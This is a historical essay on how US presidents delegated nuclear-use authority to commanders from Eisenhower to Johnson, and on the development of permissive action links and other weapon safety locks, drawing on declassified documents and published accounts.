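The third doubt is the most serious. If Soviet bombers attacked an American army in Germany, a commander could call destroying the bombers' home airfields self-defence, but officials in Moscow would see nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

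Eisenhower sent the draft back for tighter wording, and the officials returned on 19 December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State* records that in the first half of that meeting Eisenhower approved a plan to spread nuclear weapons among more bases, but said he felt control over them was slipping. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that spreading them out reduced control but said that weapons kept far away might not arrive in time.

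The new wording of the instructions allowed commanders to pursue attackers into any territory except the Soviet Union, and into the Soviet Union if the United States itself was under attack. Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only when the enemy had used nuclear weapons. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, said they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas.

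Eisenhower then tested the text with cases. He asked whether a commander whose aircraft carrier had been hit by two torpedoes from an enemy submarine would decide that the fleet wasn't safe until somebody had destroyed targets on land. He cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he didn't want anyone to turn into a major attack. In a fight with China, he thought, the United States might hit the bases that threatened its forces but would not bomb Chungking with big weapons. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, assured him that the text laid down only principles, and that each commander would get separate instructions for Eisenhower to approve. Eisenhower let the matter pass but kept the letter to study instead of signing it.

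During the same discussion, news arrived that an American satellite was broadcasting Eisenhower's voice from orbit. Better communications would remove much of the reason for the instructions, but not for many years.

According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower approved the general instructions early in 1959, subject to later revision. The surviving copy includes changes up to 12 May 1960. On 2 November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles. He was worried about "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders, and he wanted to approve the wording of any further guidance himself. He also asked Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they were all of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions, which suggests he thought the text left room for misinterpretation.

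### What the commanders could do

Around December 1959 the Joint Chiefs prepared separate orders for the heads of Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), a one-page memo to Johnson from his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gives the clearest description of the whole scheme. By then Johnson had approved an updated version, essentially the same as Eisenhower's. Bundy listed four situations.

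| Situation | What the commander could attack | Duty to reach the president first |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | The attacking aircraft or missiles | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Missile attack from the sea about to begin | The submarines or ships about to fire | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
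| Nuclear attack on the United States has happened | The Soviet Union, with a strategic attack | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

Commanders had the most freedom in the first two cases, where the explosions would occur in the air or at sea. They had to try much harder to reach the president when the weapons would fall on cities and industry. In the fourth case, unlike the third, a commander whose army was collapsing could stop trying to call Washington if the attempt would mean losing the army.

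In all these cases, the permission lasted only until the commander could speak to the president or a successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the order to the head of Strategic Air Command, limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity" and made each commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Gray had told Eisenhower that the response to an attack on forces abroad would be only enough to remove the local threat. The expiry rule worked better for manned forces than for missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch. The Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

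Eisenhower also restricted who could hold the authority. The 1957 authorisation had allowed it to be delegated as far down as the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958 he didn't want even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive it without specific presidential approval, as William Burr notes in an earlier commentary for the National Security Archive. Commanders in the Pacific reportedly passed the authority down anyway.

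Eisenhower wanted it to be "very clear" that a commander knew for a fact that an attack had taken place, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The order to the Atlantic commander, however, allowed an attack to be assumed. The commander had to work out in advance every possible way of making contact and then use them all to find out whether an attack had occurred. Only after establishing that communications were impossible could the commander "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Censors have cut the text just before this passage, so the order may also have required other evidence. Under the text that has been released, a commander could treat silence from Washington as evidence of an attack, even though a storm, a technical fault or sabotage could cause the same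 silence.

The largest gap, which Gray had confirmed to Eisenhower, was that the fourth case didn't require the enemy to use nuclear weapons first. The examples in the 1960 text included a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on an area that major American forces occupied, and even "strafing" attacks (aircraft firing guns) on a major force. The American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself if Soviet-led armies had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery and he couldn't reach the president.

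In the 1950s NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in Central Europe, so the instructions deliberately gave the commander permission to do what the alliance expected the president to order anyway. Burr adds that Eisenhower had reservations about giving this permission but tolerated the risk, because he judged that Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction and he greatly trusted his commanders.

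The estimate of Soviet caution supports delegation less than it seems to. If a real attack was very unlikely, a large share of apparent attacks would be false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack in a given year was one in a thousand, and the chance that an accident and a communications failure together would look like one was one in a hundred. A commander who acted on an apparent attack would then be starting a war ten times out of eleven. Eisenhower's conditions were supposed to make the chance of a false alarm far smaller than that, and perhaps they did. But the more a president trusted Soviet leaders not to attack, the more reliably those conditions had to keep commanders from acting on false alarms.

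### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed the president-elect the briefcase of emergency papers later known as the football. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, reports that the briefcase held a book with the policy, instructions and controls for the advance authorisations. Goodpaster explained that the authorisations were meant to ensure an enemy could not catch the country by surprise.

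Eleven days later Bundy warned Kennedy about the instructions in a memorandum on inherited policies that needed review. He wrote that an officer who was out of contact with the president might answer a large Soviet military move by starting "the thermonuclear holocaust" without asking anyone. Neither Bundy's wording nor the instructions limited this to a response to a nuclear attack.

Kennedy did not change the instructions, so they remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the Cuban crisis the Air Force test-fired an intercontinental missile, and the National Security Archive suggests that this blunder may have influenced Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. In January 1963 McNamara told other officials that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for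 an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond.

But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's instructions. The declassified record doesn't include his reasons. One likely reason is that he had no alternative ready. Withdrawing the commanders' authority would have removed the danger he described, but it would have left the forces without orders if a Soviet strike killed the president. Improving the command system would have taken years.

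Succession was also complicated. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes that Johnson's military aide took when the Joint Chiefs briefed the president on 4 March 1964. According to the notes, if commanders couldn't reach the president, the vice president would decide, and if there was no vice president, the power would pass to McNamara. The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy the previous November. A commander looking for the person "empowered to act" in the president's place could therefore have been directed to McNamara by the Pentagon, although the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

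At the same meeting, Johnson agreed to release American nuclear air defence weapons to Canadian forces if there was a surprise attack or the United States had declared its highest state of alert. On 26 March he approved the updated instructions, understanding that they were basically the same as those Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued.

Six months later, during the presidential election campaign, Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, spoke publicly about commanders' authority over nuclear weapons. Johnson denied that any such advance authority existed, although he had approved it in March. On 22 September Bundy advised him to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. In the one-page summary that followed the next day, Bundy distinguished weapons that would destroy cities from those that would explode in the upper atmosphere or at sea, and suggested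 that the White House might take account of the difference in anything it said over the next few days. Such a statement would have been only partly true, but much closer to the facts than the denial, which Johnson never corrected.

Dulles gave a serious reason for secrecy in 1958, which was that allied governments might restrict American bases if they knew about the advance authority. But the denial weakens Truman's argument from accountability, because voters in 1964 were choosing between Goldwater, who had raised the issue, and Johnson, who falsely told them there was nothing to discuss.

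### Furtherance

By 1964 the instructions had the code name "Furtherance". The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), a record of a White House conversation on 14 October 1968, shows how dangerous they had become. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, told Johnson that the instructions covered the case in which the president "has been killed or cannot be found", and recommended three changes.

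The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. The first change allowed the response to be limited and to target only one of the two countries, because the attack might be small or accidental. Second, commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, "not nuclear as is now in the plan". Third, commanders would get two documents instead of one. Burr identifies the additional document as a reference list of American agreements with foreign governments about nuclear weapons.

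Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the change was essential, saying, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs had consulted the commanders, and every chief at the table agreed. The officers who held the authority were content to see it cut back, which is inconsistent with the idea that generals were determined to keep their freedom to fire.

Clifford's account of the old orders is hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. The Joint Chiefs' 1959 text allowed retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack", and Bundy told Johnson in 1964 that the target would be the Soviet Union. Neither suggests that China would be attacked for something the Soviet Union had done. The war plan is the most likely explanation. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, written in 1960, provided for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including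 China. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that this was unfair to China if China had done nothing. A later version let the president withhold the attack on a particular country. Burr thinks that the 1964 Furtherance orders did not instruct commanders acting without a president to do the same. If so, the wording about the responsible enemy had little effect, because an officer could only carry out the existing plan.

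Johnson approved the changes on 15 October. The commanders were briefed on 4 November, and the new orders took effect on a date that censors have redacted. The implementing papers also specified how the "personal authority" of four commanders would pass to others if they were unavailable. Those four ran continental air defence, Strategic Air Command, and the Pacific and European commands. An enemy able to kill the president might well kill the commanders too, so they soon needed substitutes as well.

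Burr asks why the change took until the last months of Johnson's presidency, given that McNamara had argued for more flexible war plans for years. The 1968 notes contain no explanation. The strategic balance had certainly changed. In the 1950s American planners could hope that a huge first strike would leave the Soviet Union with little to retaliate with. By 1968 Soviet forces could retaliate on a large scale whatever the Americans did, so an automatic full strike after an accident would have brought a full strike in return.

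### Hair trigger or brake?

The political scientist Peter Roman called his 1998 study of Eisenhower's decisions "Ike's Hair Trigger". According to Burr, a senior analyst at the National Security Archive, Roman asked why "civilian leaders willingly reduced their control" over so critical a matter and accepted the extra danger. Burr argues in his own 1998 commentary that presidents issued the instructions partly to make a catastrophic nuclear exchange less likely.

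The best evidence for Burr's view is the rule about forces abroad. Eisenhower and his successors thought that a war would probably begin with a crisis somewhere like Berlin. If it did, and the American commander lost touch with Washington, the rule allowed him to use nuclear weapons against the troops attacking him but not against the Soviet Union. This made it possible to confine a battle to Germany. Eisenhower's interventions in the drafting in 1958 and 1959 also support Burr's view, because nearly all of them made the text narrower.

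The distinction between hostile forces and the Soviet homeland might not have kept a nuclear war limited. Burr concedes that Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war, and that the first integrated war plans called for a massive opening attack, which conflicted with any wish to contain a war. The distinction would also have been difficult to apply to missiles and aircraft that fought from bases in the homeland.

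Burr's reading hardly works for retaliation after an attack on the United States. The record he published in 2012 shows that, by 1968, the president's death could have led to a full attack on two countries, even if the original strike had been small or accidental. Burr calls that arrangement perilously inflexible.

Eisenhower's conditions required something close to a catastrophe, so "hair trigger" isn't quite the right description. But the same officer who wanted to fire would judge whether the assault was major, whether there was time to call, whether enough effort had gone into calling, and how much force would remove the threat. In the situations the instructions were written for, nobody else could check those judgments. Eisenhower could reduce the risk of misjudgment by choosing a few commanders he trusted and sending Gates to talk to them, but he couldn't eliminate it by changing the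 wording of the instructions.

Any answer to Roman's question should also compare the instructions with the realistic alternative. In the central case the president was dead or cut off and had no control to give up, so presidents were choosing between a commander with instructions and a commander without any. This argument is strongest for air defence and for retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack. It is weakest for a conventional attack on forces abroad, when the president would probably be alive in Washington and a few hours of lost contact could have decided whether the war became nuclear. The case for allowing nuclear use in that situation was never very good, and Johnson's advisers removed that permission in 1968.

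### When advance authority ended

Nobody outside the government knows for certain whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's version of Furtherance. Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, found that some form of pre-delegation continued at least into the late 1980s. The last formal authority to end appears to have been for air defence, where the policy had begun. Knight-Boyle, relying on Lewis and Tertrais's *The Finger on the Button* (2019), reports that until 1992 the head of the joint American-Canadian air defence command could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend either country, under severe restrictions and only after trying repeatedly to reach the civilian leadership.

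General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The benefits had also shrunk, because fewer situations would require an officer to act alone once commanders had satellite warning and several ways of receiving an order, rather than the radar screen and unreliable line to Washington of Eisenhower's time. Burr suggests that plans to keep the government running, which Presidents Carter and Reagan expanded, may have served the same purpose as advance authority by protecting a line of civilian successors. If those plans work, the forces can wait for a legitimate order instead of needing one in advance.

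Much of the older record was still secret when the National Security Archive last reported on it. In 2001, reviewers withheld parts of the 1959–60 instructions, apparently because the Defense Department's representative objected that those parts related to war plans still in effect. They have also withheld the list of people who were allowed to know about the instructions. When Burr published the Furtherance papers in 2012, censors had blacked out most of the 1964 instructions, a comment McNamara had made about them, and much of the 1968 revision. They had even removed the opening paragraph of an October 1968 cable, which dealt with the president's control over carrying out the war plan, although an earlier release had included it.

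Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not settle whether pre-delegation survived in some form. Knight-Boyle wrote in 2025 that presidents have eliminated it entirely. Kehler's testimony makes that more likely, but the Pentagon's assurances that the president remains the sole authority don't prove it. An official could truthfully have said the same in 1960, because under NSC 5602/1 the president also decided what to authorise in advance.

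## The case for locks: permissive action links

Eisenhower's instructions told a few commanders when they could use nuclear weapons, but nothing in the weapons enforced those conditions. A general who misjudged an attack could fire, and so could a junior officer who had never heard of the instructions but had a bomb and the means to deliver it. Supporters of coded locks argue that orders and trust are not enough, and that a weapon should be unusable until someone higher up supplies a code.

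The American government defines a permissive action link (PAL) as any device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a set code. Some locks are inside the warhead, and others are in the equipment that launches it.

### A switch meant for mines

Fred Iklé was a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), he proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. He also wanted more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from arming until they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

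The first American PAL came out of work on the sensors. William Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) explains that the sensors could not protect demolition munitions, which soldiers would place by hand like mines. These munitions don't accelerate or fall, so a sensor has nothing distinctive to detect. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, instead invented an electromechanical switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside the weapon. The switch was meant to prevent accidents, though the pulses were a kind of code.

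In 1960 two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the switch to Harold Agnew of Los Alamos in a routine briefing. Late that year Agnew toured European bases with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as its scientific adviser. In one published account, Agnew asked the young sentry beside an armed allied aircraft what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

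### What worried the committee

Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, described the tour to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session in September 1962. According to the transcript published by the National Security Archive, Holifield said that the United States had technical custody of the weapons, but "just a token custody", and that friendly nations had the bombs for all practical purposes.

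Part of Holifield's complaint was legal. The Atomic Energy Act restricted the transfer and possession of nuclear weapons and did not use the word "custody". Holifield thought the Defense Department was using the word to cover arrangements Congress had never approved, and that most members of Congress still believed the law was working as they had written it. He was willing to change the law, but he would not pretend that it was being followed.

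He also worried about what an ally's own people might do. Some governments were unstable, and the committee feared sabotage, espionage or what Holifield called "a Colonel's Revolt". A similar revolt took place in April 1961, a few months after the tour, when French generals seized power in Algiers while a French test device stood ready in the Sahara. The government in Paris had the device exploded, reportedly to keep it away from the rebels.

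Agnew saw that Sandia's safety switch could address this danger if Americans kept the code. An allied squadron could then have a bomb on its aircraft but be unable to detonate it. The committee recommended electronic devices of this kind in its report to President Kennedy in February 1961.

### The options in front of Kennedy

The armed forces were not eager to adopt locks. Three official committees studied the matter during 1961 and the following winter, and some opposed any lock because they considered ordinary security sufficient. Sandia had been calling its device a "prescribed action link", but the services insisted on "permissive", which emphasised what the device would allow officers to do.

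General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the laboratories in 1962. In Taylor's *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) he described two competing designs:

- Sandia had a fairly simple combination lock that would be ready that autumn for Jupiter missiles, the medium-range missiles the United States had placed in Italy and Turkey. It would guard against deliberate misuse, but would only delay a skilled intruder for two to four hours.
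- The Livermore laboratory, where a research programme had begun partly in connection with Iklé's work, was designing a system to withstand tampering and theft as well. It would take several years to perfect, would not fit existing weapons, and would need a special communications network to deliver the code in time.

Taylor noticed that the scientists were setting their own objectives because nobody in government had given them any. They needed to know, among other things, where in the chain of command the code would be held. The level of control depended more on this than on the lock's design.

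Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible purposes for a lock in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). In order of technical difficulty, they were: to stop a lone "psychotic"; to meet the legal and political requirements of American control; to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle; and to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures partly achieved the first. The last could not be achieved until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

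Wiesner then worked out how quickly the best available equipment could go into weapons already in Europe. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated costs for five versions of a crash programme.

| Alternative | Weapons to get locks | Total cost ($ million) | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | 2.9 | June 1963 |
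| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British delivery systems based in Britain | 8.1 | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those British systems | 10.2 | December 1963 |
| IV | The same, plus American forces' weapons for NATO, except those based in Britain | 15.2 | March 1964 |
| V | The same, plus American weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | 23.4 | August 1964 |

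Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock for the time being. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, troops would keep a part needed to arm the weapon in a safe that could destroy its contents. The programme had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front.

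Kennedy chose Alternative V on 6 June. His order covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He also told the Atomic Energy Commission to start urgent research on more advanced locks.

### The fear of being disarmed

Locks for the allies' weapons alone would have cost $10.2 million. The other $13.2 million in the budget was for weapons that American forces held, and this part drew objections. The Joint Committee had started the campaign for locks, but Holifield told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone further than the committee expected. He saw no need for locks on American ships, where no foreigner could reach the weapons and a lock might cause delay.

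Lemnitzer agreed. The Joint Chiefs accepted that locks were useful in some places, but he warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device rushed into service. Communications in a nuclear war would be unreliable. If an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops might have working weapons they could not use.

Holifield knew the problem was real because the committee had found officers at one base in Europe relying on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Lemnitzer said that new systems would be working by the end of the year.

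Wiesner had already answered part of this objection in his memorandum. The lock's number could be held at any level of command. If necessary, the government could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire as before. He also argued that the simplest arrangement should work wherever headquarters could send an order to fire, because it could send the number the same way. A unit that couldn't receive the number probably couldn't receive an order either, and it had no right to fire without one.

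That reply works as long as nobody may fire without an order, but Kennedy had left some commanders' advance authority in force. Those commanders could use the weapons only if they also held the codes, so whoever decided where to keep the codes also decided how much of the delegated authority could be used.

Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon wanted the same rules for everyone in NATO, probably to avoid openly insulting the allies. This was one of two reasons for locking American weapons as well. The officials had already removed one type of weapon from American units on alert because they had decided not to give it to allied units. Holifield thought the principle of equal treatment was completely wrong, because the law required the government to judge each country on its merits.

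The other reason was Wiesner's third aim, which named American forces along with allied ones. Some American officers worried about their own superiors. General Horace Wade, who had served under Thomas Power at Strategic Air Command, later recalled worrying that "General Power was not stable". Power could have launched the bombers, and Eisenhower had given advance authority to his position, among others. The 1962 order didn't touch Power's weapons in the United States, but Wade's concern shows that a president might want to restrain American commanders as well as allies.

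The locks also helped the services. General Twining had described to Eisenhower a choice between having weapons close at hand and keeping control of them. Locks eased that choice because the military could send weapons forward in a crisis, so that one attack could not destroy them all, without handing over the ability to fire them. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott 2005) points out the awkward consequence that a measure meant to restrict nuclear weapons made it easier to put them in more places.

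### Slower than planned

The Jupiter missiles were due to get the simple lock in the autumn of 1962, but those in Turkey still lacked it when the Cuban missile crisis began in October. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. This order had the same purpose as a lock, but it depended on a few Americans acting in time at bases where Turkish forces controlled the missiles.

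The programme also needed repeated attention from the top. According to the *Document Library* of the website The President and the Bomb, "Project PAL" received the highest national priority in March 1963, an order about a lock for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, followed in August, and in July 1964 the Pentagon was writing to the White House about a modified installation plan. (Whether the Air Force then set the Minuteman codes to all zeros is still in dispute.)

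According to Stevens, Cotter and Smith carried a sample lock to briefings in Washington as hand luggage, which weighed about 25 pounds with the controller and batteries. Later they went to Europe to help officers work out a system for storing and releasing the codes. When the batteries and chargers proved unreliable, two more Sandia engineers took over, and part of their job was to calm the extreme resentment of some military people.

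In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PAL. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, learned this during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, recounts this in his memoir and adds that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. The committee had feared a very similar situation in 1960. Fitting the remaining locks took two more years.

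### How a lock works

A nuclear weapon can't explode until electrical power has passed through a series of parts in the right order. In principle, a permissive action link (PAL) is a switch that stays open somewhere along that path until someone enters the right code. Closing the switch doesn't fire the weapon, but it allows the normal arming steps to go ahead.

Designers also rely on a few other published principles. They put the lock deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. Later models also limit the number of wrong entries, which makes even a short code hard to guess. A code of *d* digits has 10^*d* possible values, so someone who gets *k* different guesses has a *k* in 10^*d* chance of finding it. For example, five guesses give a five in a million chance of finding a six-digit code and a five in a trillion chance of finding a twelve-digit one.

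The third principle, that a weapon should become unusable if anyone interferes with its lock, came from Livermore. From 1961 its scientists pursued this idea instead of trying to build an indestructible lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it would work. A weapon disabled in this way would have to go back to the factory. Sandia later received the main responsibility for advanced locks and took over much of the Livermore concept, but Stevens reports that by the mid-1960s the advanced designs were complete and still had no customer in the armed forces.

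Some locks are in the missile rather than the warhead. In the 1980s the Army planned computerised drills for the Pershing II missile in which the countdown would stop one second before take-off. Stevens formally objected that this risked a deliberate launch without orders. An Army captain on the project solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal, according to the National Security Archive.

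The unlocking code operates the hardware, while the code on the president's card only identifies the speaker. A genuine order cannot unlock a weapon without the unlocking code, and obtaining that code does not give a person the right to use it.

### From combination locks to coded systems

American engineers sort electronic and electromechanical PALs into lettered categories. The designs are secret, and published descriptions differ in detail, but the general development is clear.

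| Type | Length of code | Main features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later more | Two people can each know part of the number | Artillery shells, demolition munitions, Honest John missiles |
| Category A | Four digits | Crews enter the code with a portable device | Pershing missile |
| Category B | Four digits | Aircrews can operate it from the cockpit | Older bombs such as the B28 and B43 |
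| Category C | Six digits | Limit on wrong entries | Possibly only a late version of B |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepts several codes, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon | Lance missile, some B61 bombs |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong entries | Later B61 bombs |

Category A set no limit on wrong entries, so it relied on guards staying close to the weapon. With Category B's cockpit controls, a crew could take off with a locked bomb and unlock it only after receiving an order in the air. The B-1 bomber lacks this equipment, so its crews have to unlock the bombs before take-off. According to Elliott, a separate coded switch on the aircraft then prevents them from releasing the bombs until they receive another code.

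The multiple codes in Category D let headquarters unlock one group of weapons for a limited presidential order and leave the rest locked. If all the weapons had shared one code, sending it would have let crews use the whole arsenal.

In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the older mechanical combination locks, and some of these locks were in use as late as 1987. Strategic bombers and missiles based in the United States received coded controls by about 1977. Codes need to be changed regularly, and between 1995 and 2004 the United States introduced a computerised system for recoding and managing its locked weapons.

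Guards may also need to wreck a weapon before an enemy captures it. In the 1960s, troops in Europe trained to do this with explosive charges fixed to the outside of the weapons. Stevens watched one of these drills and admired the soldiers' efficiency, but later reflected on the damage a real demolition would do to the surroundings. Blowing up a nuclear weapon like this can scatter plutonium. Command disablement, which came with the later locks, lets authorised people use a code to make vital parts of the weapon useless. Stevens defines it modestly, as ways to put a weapon out of action for a period of time against a specific threat.

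### Locks against people, links against accidents

PALs are easy to confuse with stronglinks and weaklinks because they all stop power from reaching the parts that fire the weapon. A PAL is designed to prevent unauthorized use, while stronglinks and weaklinks are designed to prevent accidental detonation in events such as fires, crashes and lightning strikes.

The pattern that opens a stronglink is typically 24 signals long. According to Elliott, one wrong signal jams the stronglink and blocks further attempts. Weapons generally have two stronglinks in a row. One opens when it receives a pattern that has to come from a person, and the other opens only after the weapon has sensed the right flight path.

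Two gates are used because of the arithmetic. If the chance that an accident opens one gate is no more than one in a thousand, and the gates fail independently, the chance that it opens both is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is the American standard for a weapon in an accident. The calculation breaks down if a single cause, such as a fire, can open both gates at once. Engineers therefore build the two in different ways, and rely on the weaklinks, such as capacitors that melt early, for a fire hot enough to damage both.

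The code for a PAL has to be secret, unlike the signal for a stronglink, because a PAL is meant to stop unauthorized people rather than accidents such as fires.

Sandia deliberately used separate hardware and separate teams for the two kinds of device because, Stevens explains, they should open at different times. The safety gate should open as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, while the control lock should open soon after the order arrives, so that the crew is ready. If one device did both jobs, unlocking a bomb on the runway would also remove its protection in a crash on take-off.

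Something close to that happened with a version of the B61 bomb that NATO's F-4 fighters carried on alert. The old F-4 had no equipment for sending the safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as possible, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead disabled that safety feature during loading, so the aircraft stood on alert with only one of the two features working. Stevens calls this perhaps the clearest example of the conflict between safety and readiness.

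The worst American accidents show why a PAL can't replace a safety device. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to the National Security Archive, a single switch still set to "safe" kept it from exploding. Nobody had tried to use the bomb without authorization, which is what a PAL is meant to prevent.

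### Two navies that relied on trust

For decades, the US Navy did not use PALs at sea. Its weapons there were never in foreign hands and would have been hard to capture. Messages also reach submerged submarines slowly and with difficulty, so a code that failed to arrive was a more serious risk for a submarine than for an air base. PALs protected some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, only ashore.

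The Navy had its own controls. For many weapons on ships, it used a removable part that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. This left control with that commander, whereas a PAL can give it to someone far away. The Navy considered even this intolerable for submarine missiles because it would slow their launch. Submarines relied on procedure instead. A launch required several officers with access to different safes, and much of the rest of the crew had to bring the submarine to the right depth and speed.

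The need for so many people protected against one disturbed officer, but much less against a captain who had convinced the crew that an order was genuine, since most of them never saw the message. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile also found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with it and cause a launch. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes after civilian officials judged its first proposal inadequate.

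The exemption ended after the Cold War. The Defense Department's 1994 review of nuclear policy called for coded controls on every American nuclear weapon system, and in 1997 the Navy completed the Trident coded control device. A key that a submarine's crew needs for a launch is now kept in a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. Before the device was in place, a crew could in theory have conspired to launch without any code from outside, which Elliott mistakenly described as still possible in 2005.

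Britain decided against such locks. In the 1960s Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted them on British weapons. The Royal Navy replied that it would be offensive to suggest that senior officers might disobey clear orders. The BBC's *Newsnight*, which reported the exchange in 2007, also found that the Royal Air Force's own nuclear bombs had no coded lock. Crews armed them with a key much like one for a bicycle lock until the RAF retired the last of the bombs in 1998. British submarines carry the same Trident missiles as American ones, but British crews need no code from shore to launch them.

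The British argument from honour is weak, because the two-person rule also assumes that any officer might go wrong, and navies apply it without treating it as an insult. The argument from geography is better. Britain is small, its government is concentrated in London, and it usually has only one missile submarine on patrol. If the missiles were locked and a surprise attack killed everyone who held the codes, that submarine would be useless, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to attack. The United States has many more places from which to send a code. Britain therefore accepts the risk of a disloyal crew so that the submarine can still fire if the government is unable to send orders. In that case, it relies on sealed letters from the prime minister.

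Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorization, despite numerous accidents and close calls. That record includes the years before locks existed and all of Britain's years without them, so it can't show how much the locks have helped. They may have prevented something nobody knows about, or officers may have been trustworthy all along.

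### Offers to other countries

American officials thought they would be safer if other nuclear states had locks too, since an unauthorised launch by a rival could be as deadly as a planned one. In the early 1970s they helped France through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This avoided handing over designs directly.

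In 1971 the United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union. Reed says that the Soviets were not interested and relied on people watching other people, but a former Soviet general has implied that they had some technical controls, and other accounts say they developed a system like the American one. China asked for help in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way for Washington to switch off their weapons, and Pakistan reportedly developed its own locks.

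Ukraine shows how much difference a lock can make. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the third-largest nuclear stockpile in the world, but it could not use the weapons because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give them up.

### What the right code leaves open

The Ukrainian case is the best argument for locks, because the weapons were in Ukraine while the ability to use them remained outside the country. A lock likewise prevents anyone without the code from using a bomb, whether it is on an allied aircraft or in a bunker that enemy troops are about to overrun. This means that only people with access to the code have to be trusted, rather than everyone with access to a weapon.

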